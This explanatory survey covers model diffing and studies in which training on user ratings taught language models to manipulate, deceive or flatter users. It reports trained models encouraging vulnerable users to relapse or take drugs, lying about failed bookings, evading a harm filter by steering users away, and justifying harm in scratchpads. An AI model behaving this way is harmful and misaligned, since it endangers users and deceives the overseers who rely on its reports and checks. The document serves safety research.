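# Comparing language models before and after feedback training to locate learned manipulation

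## What it means to compare a model before and after training

Model diffing means comparing two related language models to find how they differ, usually when one has had training that the other has not. Researchers compare the numbers the models compute internally, their weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or the text they write. Much of the interest comes from safety work. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and that training can produce unintended habits such as flattery. Worse, a model could learn to manipulate only the users whose ratings reward it. Tests with ordinary users would not reveal this, which is why examining what training changed inside the model is appealing.

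### From base model to chat model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

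The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Next, feedback optimization makes the model more likely to give responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a separate reward model learns from those choices to score any response, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs.

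In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also works without pairs. It only needs each response to be marked as desirable or undesirable. Chatbot users do this when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, so KTO is the natural method for training on their ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

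Left unchecked, this kind of training can push a model into high-scoring nonsense, because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people value. Developers therefore tie the model to its starting point. In RLHF the quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where β sets how tight the tie is. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of P × log(P/Q), where P is the new model's probability for a response and Q the starting model's. Identical models have a KL of zero. If the starting model splits evenly between two replies and the new one gives the first reply 90% of the time, the KL is about 0.37. DPO and KTO also measure the new model against a reference copy, inside their own formulas.

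The penalty can leave a small group of users poorly protected. For each prompt separately, the best policy under this objective gives every response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the starting model gives a manipulative reply 1% of the time, β is 0.1, and one kind of user rates that reply one point above everything else. The best policy gives the reply to those users 99.6% of the time, and still gives it 1% of the time to users who rate all replies alike. The KL on the first group's prompts is large, about 4.6, but if they are 2% of users, the average over everyone is only 0.09. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and it can only reinforce replies that the model samples. Still, a small average distance from the starting model is no evidence that the trained model treats all its users the same way.

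### What can be read inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries along a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the value of a token's vector at a given layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that appears repeatedly in diffing research, each activation has 2,304 entries.

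A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the entries one at a time works badly. Concepts seem to correspond more often to directions, which are particular mixtures of all the entries. A direction that corresponds to a concept is called a feature, or latent. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for the term: a feature's activity should predict that a concept is present, and changing the feature should change how the concept shows up in behaviour.

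Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, to find features without knowing in advance what to look for. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds these up to rebuild the activation. The standard version minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength, and the penalty keeps the list sparse.

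For example, let an activation have two entries, (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the activation exactly, for a total strength of 7. A strength of 5 on the third direction alone also rebuilds it exactly, and the penalty favours this smaller total. The encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the third direction, while learned thresholds hold the other two strengths at zero. Suppose a researcher notices that this third feature is strong mainly on texts full of compliments and labels it "flattery". She then runs the same text through a later checkpoint (a copy of the model saved further on in training) and gets (4.2, 5.6). Both entries have changed, but the only feature whose strength has changed is flattery, which has risen from 5 to 7.

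Real dictionaries hold thousands of features, and researchers guess their labels from examples. They can test a guess by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction in the activations while the model is writing, then checking whether the behaviour changes as the label predicts. Researchers also often build steering directions without an SAE, by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on another. One such direction, built from prompts a model refuses and prompts it complies with, strongly raises or lowers the model's refusal rate. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction built from one kind of prompt may fail on another, and that steering can change a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Successful steering is good evidence that a direction can influence a behaviour, but much weaker evidence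 about how the behaviour normally arises.

### Why study the difference

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) define model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. They study these changes because fine-tuning typically takes far less computing than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model.

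The assumption that fine-tuning is a small change fits DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 well. By Lambert's figures, its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for the base model. But he expects the share to keep growing, and as of 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. For frontier models, the assumption is now safer for one training step than for all the training that follows the base model. Diffing can also be justified without this assumption. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models of different designs, on the grounds that as models grow more complex, knowing what changed is more useful than analysing each new model exhaustively. Crosscoders are SAEs that learn one set of features for two models. Diffing doesn't always require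 access to a model's internals, either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between two models' outputs, and it did about as well as an SAE-based method.

Comparing a model before and after training can reveal a feature that only one version has, or a feature that both have but use differently. For manipulation, the second seems more likely. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing from it. Feedback training may only need to make the model use this existing ability in new situations, and a search for new features alone would miss that change. According to Minder and colleagues, it is a common hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model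 already has, but there is no conclusive evidence for it.

### What "localize" can mean

Localizing learned manipulation might mean finding the training stage that produced it. This requires testing for the behaviour at each of a series of checkpoints. A developer can use the results to identify which data or ratings to fix, but not to learn about the model's internals.

The aim might instead be to find a direction in activation space, or a set of weights, that carries the behaviour. Researchers then search across layers and token positions for the place where an intervention has the most effect. Barez and colleagues caution that transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Removing it might weaken the manipulation without ending it.

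The comparison also requires finding the inputs that trigger the behaviour. This is probably the hardest part when the manipulation targets particular users, and the other searches depend on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users "gameable" if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback. If a model changes its behaviour only for gameable users, and the comparison uses only prompts from other users, the two checkpoints may look almost identical at every layer.

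### Which two models to compare

A base model and its chat version are the easiest pair to obtain, since developers of open models often release both, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training. When Minder and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma 2 2B, the features specific to the chat model included ones for false information, personal questions put to the model, several kinds of refusal, and the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. These findings describe chat training as a whole, not which stage produced each feature. If a flattery feature appeared in such a list, it could just as well have come from the sample answers in supervised fine-tuning as from the ratings.

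Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after feedback optimization removes that ambiguity. Tülu 3, for example, was trained in three separate stages: supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with answers a program can check. Comparing the models from just before and just after the second stage isolates the effect of the preference data.

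The "before" and "after" versions are harder to identify for frontier models. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, and newer ones in which developers train separate specialists and then distil them into a single model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten. If user ratings shaped only one of the nine, the natural comparison is between versions of that specialist before and after that training, and distillation adds another step between the specialist and the released model. The companies with the most complex recipes have not published them in full, so an outsider may not know which two versions to ask for.

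Even the right two checkpoints differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. If the feedback stage used thousands of conversations about personal troubles, the later checkpoint will represent grief, addiction and advice differently, whatever the ratings rewarded. The researcher can account for this with a matched control, a second model trained from the same starting checkpoint on the same prompts but with harmless targets or ratings. Comparing the two trained models largely cancels out what both learned from the prompts, so the remaining differences are mostly due to the ratings. Barez and colleagues describe the general design as a forked run, in which several continuations of one checkpoint differ in a single factor. They also note that repeating such runs with different random seeds helps separate the effects of the set-up from chance, which matters here because a single manipulative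 model and a single control can differ by luck.

The drawback is that somebody has to train the control. For a model already in use, the developer would have to repeat the feedback stage with ratings designed to be harmless, because ratings from real users do not come sorted into harmless and harmful.

### What would count as learned manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, whether by people or by machines. Carroll and colleagues sort the proposed definitions along four axes. *Incentive* is whether influencing the person raises the system's reward in training. *Intent* is whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning towards that influence. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt, and *harm* is whether it leaves the person worse off. Each axis has cases that are hard to classify. For example, making organ donation the default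 greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia, but many would call that a benefit.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) emphasises the process of manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people evidence they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Comparing two models' internals can provide evidence about the process at most, and testing whether the manipulation succeeded requires human participants.

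The DeepMind definition also requires the manipulator to act "deliberately", which is hard to establish for a language model. Incentive is a more workable test, because a matched control can show whether the ratings produced the behaviour. Learned manipulation here therefore means behaviour that feedback training made more likely because it earned better ratings, and that works by impairing the user's judgement (through falsehood, omission or pressure on a weakness) against the user's interests. "Interests" here means what *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about social robots, calls "reflective interests", roughly what the user would want after thinking it over.

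Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It overlaps with targeted manipulation, but a model can be sycophantic to everybody. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes excessive agreement or flattery from excessive mirroring of a user's point of view. The border between sycophancy and manipulation is blurry even for specialists. Williams and colleagues describe a chatbot therapist's encouragement of self-destructive wishes as "targeted manipulation" in one place and "extreme sycophancy" in another.

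Legitimate personalization is the other behaviour easily confused with manipulation. Models routinely treat users differently, so a test can't simply flag every model that does. Jain and colleagues found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its agreement sycophancy by 45%, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. They concede that deciding when mirroring a viewpoint becomes excessive is a normative question. Slow influence is even harder to judge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of systems that gradually shift what users want and then serve the new wants. A user changed in this way might approve of the whole process on reflection, in which case the reflective-interests test would miss the manipulation.

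Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking a prescribed medicine and feels wonderful. A personalized reply avoids the jargon he has said he dislikes but still urges him to call his doctor. A sycophantic model congratulates him, as it would anyone. A manipulative model warns most people about relapse but omits the warning for him, because his earlier messages suggest that he trusts the chatbot and rewards encouragement. His conversation alone can't show whether a model is sycophantic or manipulative, so an evaluator also has to give the same model the same disclosure from a different user.

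## Training experiments in which user ratings taught manipulation

Williams and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in 2024. They trained a model on simulated user ratings. When they then gave it the same problems from two users who differed only in character, it encouraged one and cautioned the other. Their experiments are still the clearest demonstration that ratings can teach a model to manipulate a minority of users while treating everyone else properly. Follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that training on such ratings can cause harm, but also shows that a model doesn't always single out particular users.

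### Iterated KTO, step by step

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, most of them a user's situation and first message. In each round of training, the model being trained replied to a fresh sample of these openings. A second language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct in most settings, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. A reply's score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one, so it could be a fraction such as 6.3.

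Real users give a thumbs up or thumbs down only occasionally, and the rater models were bad at imitating such sparse feedback, so the researchers ranked the conversations by score. In the standard configuration, they sampled 160 conversations per environment, labelled the top ten "thumbs up" and the bottom ten "thumbs down", and discarded the other 140.

KTO then updated the model on the labelled replies. For each reply it uses the quantity

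r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference copy)

Training increases σ(β(r − z)) for thumbs-up replies and σ(β(z − r)) for thumbs-down replies. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and z estimates how far the new model has drifted from the reference overall. The constant β, 0.1 in these runs, sets how quickly a reply's effect on training fades as its probability changes. The updated model generated the next batch of conversations, and this repeated until ratings stopped rising.

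Nobody wrote manipulative replies for the model to copy. It had to produce one by chance, and a simulated user had to like it.

### What the four settings taught

In the first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could game. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially behaved acceptably in almost every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In the "therapy talk" experiment, the model played a therapy chatbot. Each user described one of twelve kinds of problem, such as gambling, theft or drinking, and wanted to hear that they could carry on. The model learned to tell them so. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling habit suggests selling medicine from her workplace, and the trained model calls the plan clever.

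In the booking task, the model's booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model received poor ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip itself.

In the action advice setting, users were considering whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks and make users more likely to go ahead. In the political questions setting, the model inferred the user's views from the question. It already agreed with users a good deal before training, and afterwards it endorsed even extreme positions.

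Problem behaviour also rose when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. They tuned these runs less carefully, so they regard the results as a lower bound.

Some of the settings favored manipulation. Williams and colleagues told the booking model in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and they told the rater that the user dislikes errors. They concede that the good experiences in the action-advice setting are unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from plausible feedback, and their runs can't be used to estimate how often it would.

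### When only 2% of users are gameable

Not every therapy patient probably wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers split the therapy-talk users into two groups. They told the rater that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm, for example, a decision to overspend, and that the other users would like it to advise against that decision. The background notes also portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

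When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to the rest. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users shrank. This is because the 2% approve of such encouragement and the other 98% don't, so a model has to tell the groups apart to get the highest score.

For the paired test, the researchers wrote two nearly identical user descriptions that differed only in character traits. In the fullest published example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, an exhausted restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the description says he is overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model tells him to take the dose. When it says he is willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, the model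 suggests exercise or meditation and urges him not to relapse. Such pairs show that the traits alone can reverse the advice, but the evidence for the overall pattern comes from scoring many simulated users.

A model might find it easy to target users whose notes practically announce that they are gullible. Williams and colleagues therefore tried four other versions, with half the users gameable:

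- **Clear messages, no notes.** The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than in the original version.
- **Ambiguous messages, no notes.** It struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble with two turns.
- **Identical openings.** Only the later conversation could reveal the user's type. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
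- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

The colour result is the most revealing because liking red has nothing to do with vulnerability. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may slow the learning by making the model more careful at first.

Williams and colleagues also liken the outcome to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary optimization created one, triggered by a particular type of user. The researchers argue that personalization gone wrong can be indistinguishable from a backdoor, and that users could unintentionally train one into a model through their feedback. The comparison seems right for the colour version, but in the gullible version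 the trigger is less arbitrary, because the user's gullibility is also why the manipulation works.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Standard benchmarks barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used a test of toxic language and two sycophancy tests, which measure whether a user's stated opinion sways the model's quiz answers or its feedback on a piece of writing. Scores often stayed the same even when all the training users had been gameable, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

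The benchmarks did not present the situations in which the harmful behaviour appeared. Poor generalization doesn't fully explain their results, because the behaviour carried over to kinds of problem absent from training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

Adding safety data to the training mix helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve benchmark scores, which is arguably worse than no effect, because the model would look safer to a developer while still encouraging relapse.

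The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, and the model instead learned to steer users away from booking. The researchers showed the filter the failed tool calls and told it explicitly that hiding them was deceptive, but it still missed much of the steering.

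Reading the model's reasoning was not a much better safeguard. The researchers gave the model trained with 10% gameable users a scratchpad, which it had not used in training, and told it to keep questioning its own motives before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and occasionally wrote openly of exploiting a vulnerability. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were, according to the notes, certain the drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 samples advised against it. Williams and colleagues call these justifications "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

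### Later experiments: targeting some users or indulging everyone

Whether a model targets particular users seems to depend on what it can detect about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged whether the poster was at fault.

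With the users' goals hidden in training, the model became more willing to endorse everybody. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by three to four points. Signal-detection theory separates two possible explanations. Let H be the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

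discrimination d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The starting model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by about 0.46 and left d′ the same or slightly higher. With d′ fixed, that drop in c would raise the two endorsement rates to roughly 77% and 52%. The model could still tell who was at fault, but it set a lower bar for endorsing people. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request.

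Stating the goals during training changed the outcome. The model then endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, at fault or not, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than before training. This is essentially the targeting Williams and colleagues found. The hidden-goal result is still hard to reconcile with their identical-openings version, in which the model partly inferred each user's type from the conversation. The training method may explain some of the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues note that their model rarely sampled a challenging reply, so the ratings could rarely reward candour towards the users who wanted it.

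In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 older chat models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on adapted versions of therapy talk, action advice and political questions, and half the users were gameable. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They argue that GRPO therefore preserves more of a model's original caution than iterated KTO, in which a rare reply can enter training by scoring well against replies to other users.

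Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk, where model size had a correlation of −0.84 with the gap in harm between gameable users and others. They exploited gameable users more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered action advice one feature at a time. Casting the model as a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the therapy-talk result only after they also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond cautiously when told outright that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

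Two other studies tested whether the harmful effects extend beyond the training setting, but neither tested for targeting. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated therapy users, then tested it for deception in unrelated situations. The deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users. With 10% biased users, it was 31.1% after KTO and 30.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations. These changes are small, and with 20% biased users the rate after supervised fine-tuning was only 28.8%. Still, honesty tests may detect effects that the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed.

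In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, often from a low base. For example, disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

### How far simulated ratings stand in for real ones

The main weakness of all these experiments is that their users are simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that telling a simulated user to be less polite moved 11 of 18 test tasks into a different difficulty band. A simulated rater told that the user wants validation is presumably at least as sensitive to wording. Yet developers may come to rely on simulators more. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators on real conversation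 logs to rate an assistant from the user's point of view. When used as a training reward, these ratings matched those of separate judge models and cut the computing needed by more than half.

Some evidence comes from real users. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of chatbot messages. Giving this reward model a large weight in training raised heart reactions by 28% in live tests, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot became bubblier, and when it was optimized too strongly for hearts, it repeated sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots already in public use, reports that people often click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers judged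 models of user ratings unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only as one score for ranking candidate replies. Both reports show real feedback rewarding superficial charm, which is much milder than targeting vulnerable people.

The human evidence that Williams and colleagues cited has since weakened. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that feedback training made models better at convincing time-pressed people but not better at the tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the earlier paper's code. When they corrected one of its experiments, they did not find evidence for its claims. They do not dispute that feedback training creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll was a lead author of the manipulation experiments.

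The 2024 experiments were also limited to conversations of one or two turns, because training on longer ones, of up to ten steps, was unstable. The largest model is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues examined only what their models wrote, as did the later studies, and nobody in this line of work compared activations or weights before and after training.

### What a comparison of internals would have to explain

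In the paired test, changing a few words about the user's character reverses the trained model's advice, so the model must carry information from those words through to its reply. Training may only have connected two abilities the original model already had, recognizing gullible users and writing encouragement. Researchers comparing the two models would then have to identify the connection and explain why it stays inactive for other users.

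The favourite-colour model is a useful test because nothing in ordinary text should link liking red with wanting encouragement to relapse. If it produces harmful encouragement through the same mechanism as the gullible-user model and differs only in the cue, a method that works on one should partly work on the other. The version with identical openings is a harder test because its cue builds up during the conversation, so comparing activations on first messages could not distinguish the two kinds of user.

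A comparison also has to distinguish a model that endorses more readily for certain users from one that does so for everyone. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained with users' goals hidden should differ from its starting point in much the same way for all users. When goals were stated, endorsement rose for users seeking validation and fell for others, so averaging the internal changes over all users could cancel part of the effect.

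Training may have changed one thing in the models or several. The action-advice model lied about bookings even though it had not been trained on booking tasks, which suggests a general tendency to please. Filtered training replaced lies with steering, and the same tendency might cause both. If so, removing it should reduce both, but separate mechanisms would need separate fixes.

The starting model may be part of the explanation. In therapy conversations, Eshuijs and colleagues' Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no gap in harm between gameable and other users. Halfway through training, the 4-billion model's gap rose sharply, and it ended larger than those of the two smallest models, while the 7- and 14-billion models stayed much safer. Replies sampled before training had not revealed this difference. Comparing the 4-billion model before and after training could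 show what changed, but explaining why its gap grew would also require comparing it with the two larger models.

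## Which training stage makes open models agree with users

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already agreed with users' politics a good deal before Williams and colleagues trained it on simulated ratings. Researchers can look for where a model gets such habits by testing open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every training stage. Three research groups did this in 2026. One traced the agreement to preference training, another to the supervised fine-tuning before it, and the third to a mixture of pretraining and later training that depends on the kind of agreement. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how they measured agreement.

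### When optimization raises agreement

The usual explanation is that people prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences makes models more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user implies something false, and divide the possible replies into those that endorse the false belief and those that correct it. The best policy under RLHF, as before, reweights replies by exp(reward/β). Let p be the starting model's rate of agreement, M₁ the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing replies, and M₀ the same average over its correcting replies. Then

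new agreement rate = p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

and agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. When optimization is weak (a large β), it is enough to compare averages: agreement rises if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

A standard reward model sets the difference between two replies' rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, it therefore gives agreement the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply are positive on average.

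Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply in 60% of such pairs. Agreeing replies then get about 0.41 more reward, which is the log-odds, log(0.6/0.4). If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 27% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.1. When β is small, a mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree almost every time.

Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee that optimization will increase agreement, though. If 90% of agreeing replies each win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10%, perhaps dangerous ones, each win only 1%, raters still choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so very weak optimization slightly lowers agreement. At β = 1, agreement rises to 25%, because the policy drops the dangerous replies and keeps the other agreeing ones.

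To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each of a set of factual prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several replies from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more replies, the model agreed more on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less on the others.

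They also conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since a rater who holds a misconception will like to see it confirmed. They did not test this, but it matters for training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where users always rate replies to their own messages.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies whenever the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

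λ = β × log(M₁/M₀)

or zero if M₁ is already the smaller. In the 60% example λ is 0.41 whatever the value of β, and agreement stays at 20%. Of all policies that keep agreement at or below its starting level, this one is the closest in KL to the uncorrected policy, so it should sacrifice little else. It does need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against a noisy detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not try the correction in training. Even if it works, it leaves in place whatever agreement the model had before the preference stage.

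### OLMo 3: more agreement from neutral data

OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test of this account because the institute published both the checkpoints and the preference data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested each checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter version on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. They then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without proposing another answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning.

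This looks like what Shapira and colleagues predict, but the preference data do not favor replies that agree with the user. Blank and colleagues had a language model score every pair for agreement with the user's stance. About 6% of the chosen replies agreed, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact.

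The effect depended on which models had written the replies. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's reply would be better. But the larger model also abandons its answers more often when users push back, doing so 13.6% of the time on the same test, against 0.6% for the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates of abandoning answers explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

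Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered OLMo 3's rate to 0.6%, but it also damaged the model, which scored 39% on the full set of questions instead of 58%, often because it gave no usable answer. Supervised training on the chosen replies alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, while KTO raised it to 33.6%. The model apparently learns the contrast between the two writers, including traits that no single pair shows.

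None of this refutes Shapira and colleagues' mathematics, which treats each prompt separately. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of request can change how it responds to another. A rise in agreement during preference training therefore doesn't prove that anyone preferred agreement.

### Other tests point to other stages

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints along with those of Tülu 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They included the base models, which Blank and colleagues had left out, and used three existing benchmarks:

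- **SycEval** asks mathematical and medical questions and pushes a specific wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. Half of these challenges follow the model's answer and half come before the question.
- **The Perez questions** give a user's biography and views, then ask for the model's opinion on a related issue.
- **ELEPHANT** consists largely of requests for personal advice. A judge model marks replies that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

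Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, by an average of 4.2 points. On average, the supervised checkpoints were about as sycophantic as the final models. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The table compares their results with those of Blank and colleagues for the two models both groups tested. Each number is the percentage of replies counted as sycophantic.

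| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection only (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| | Tülu 3 | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| SycEval (Yang and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
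| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez opinions (Yang and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
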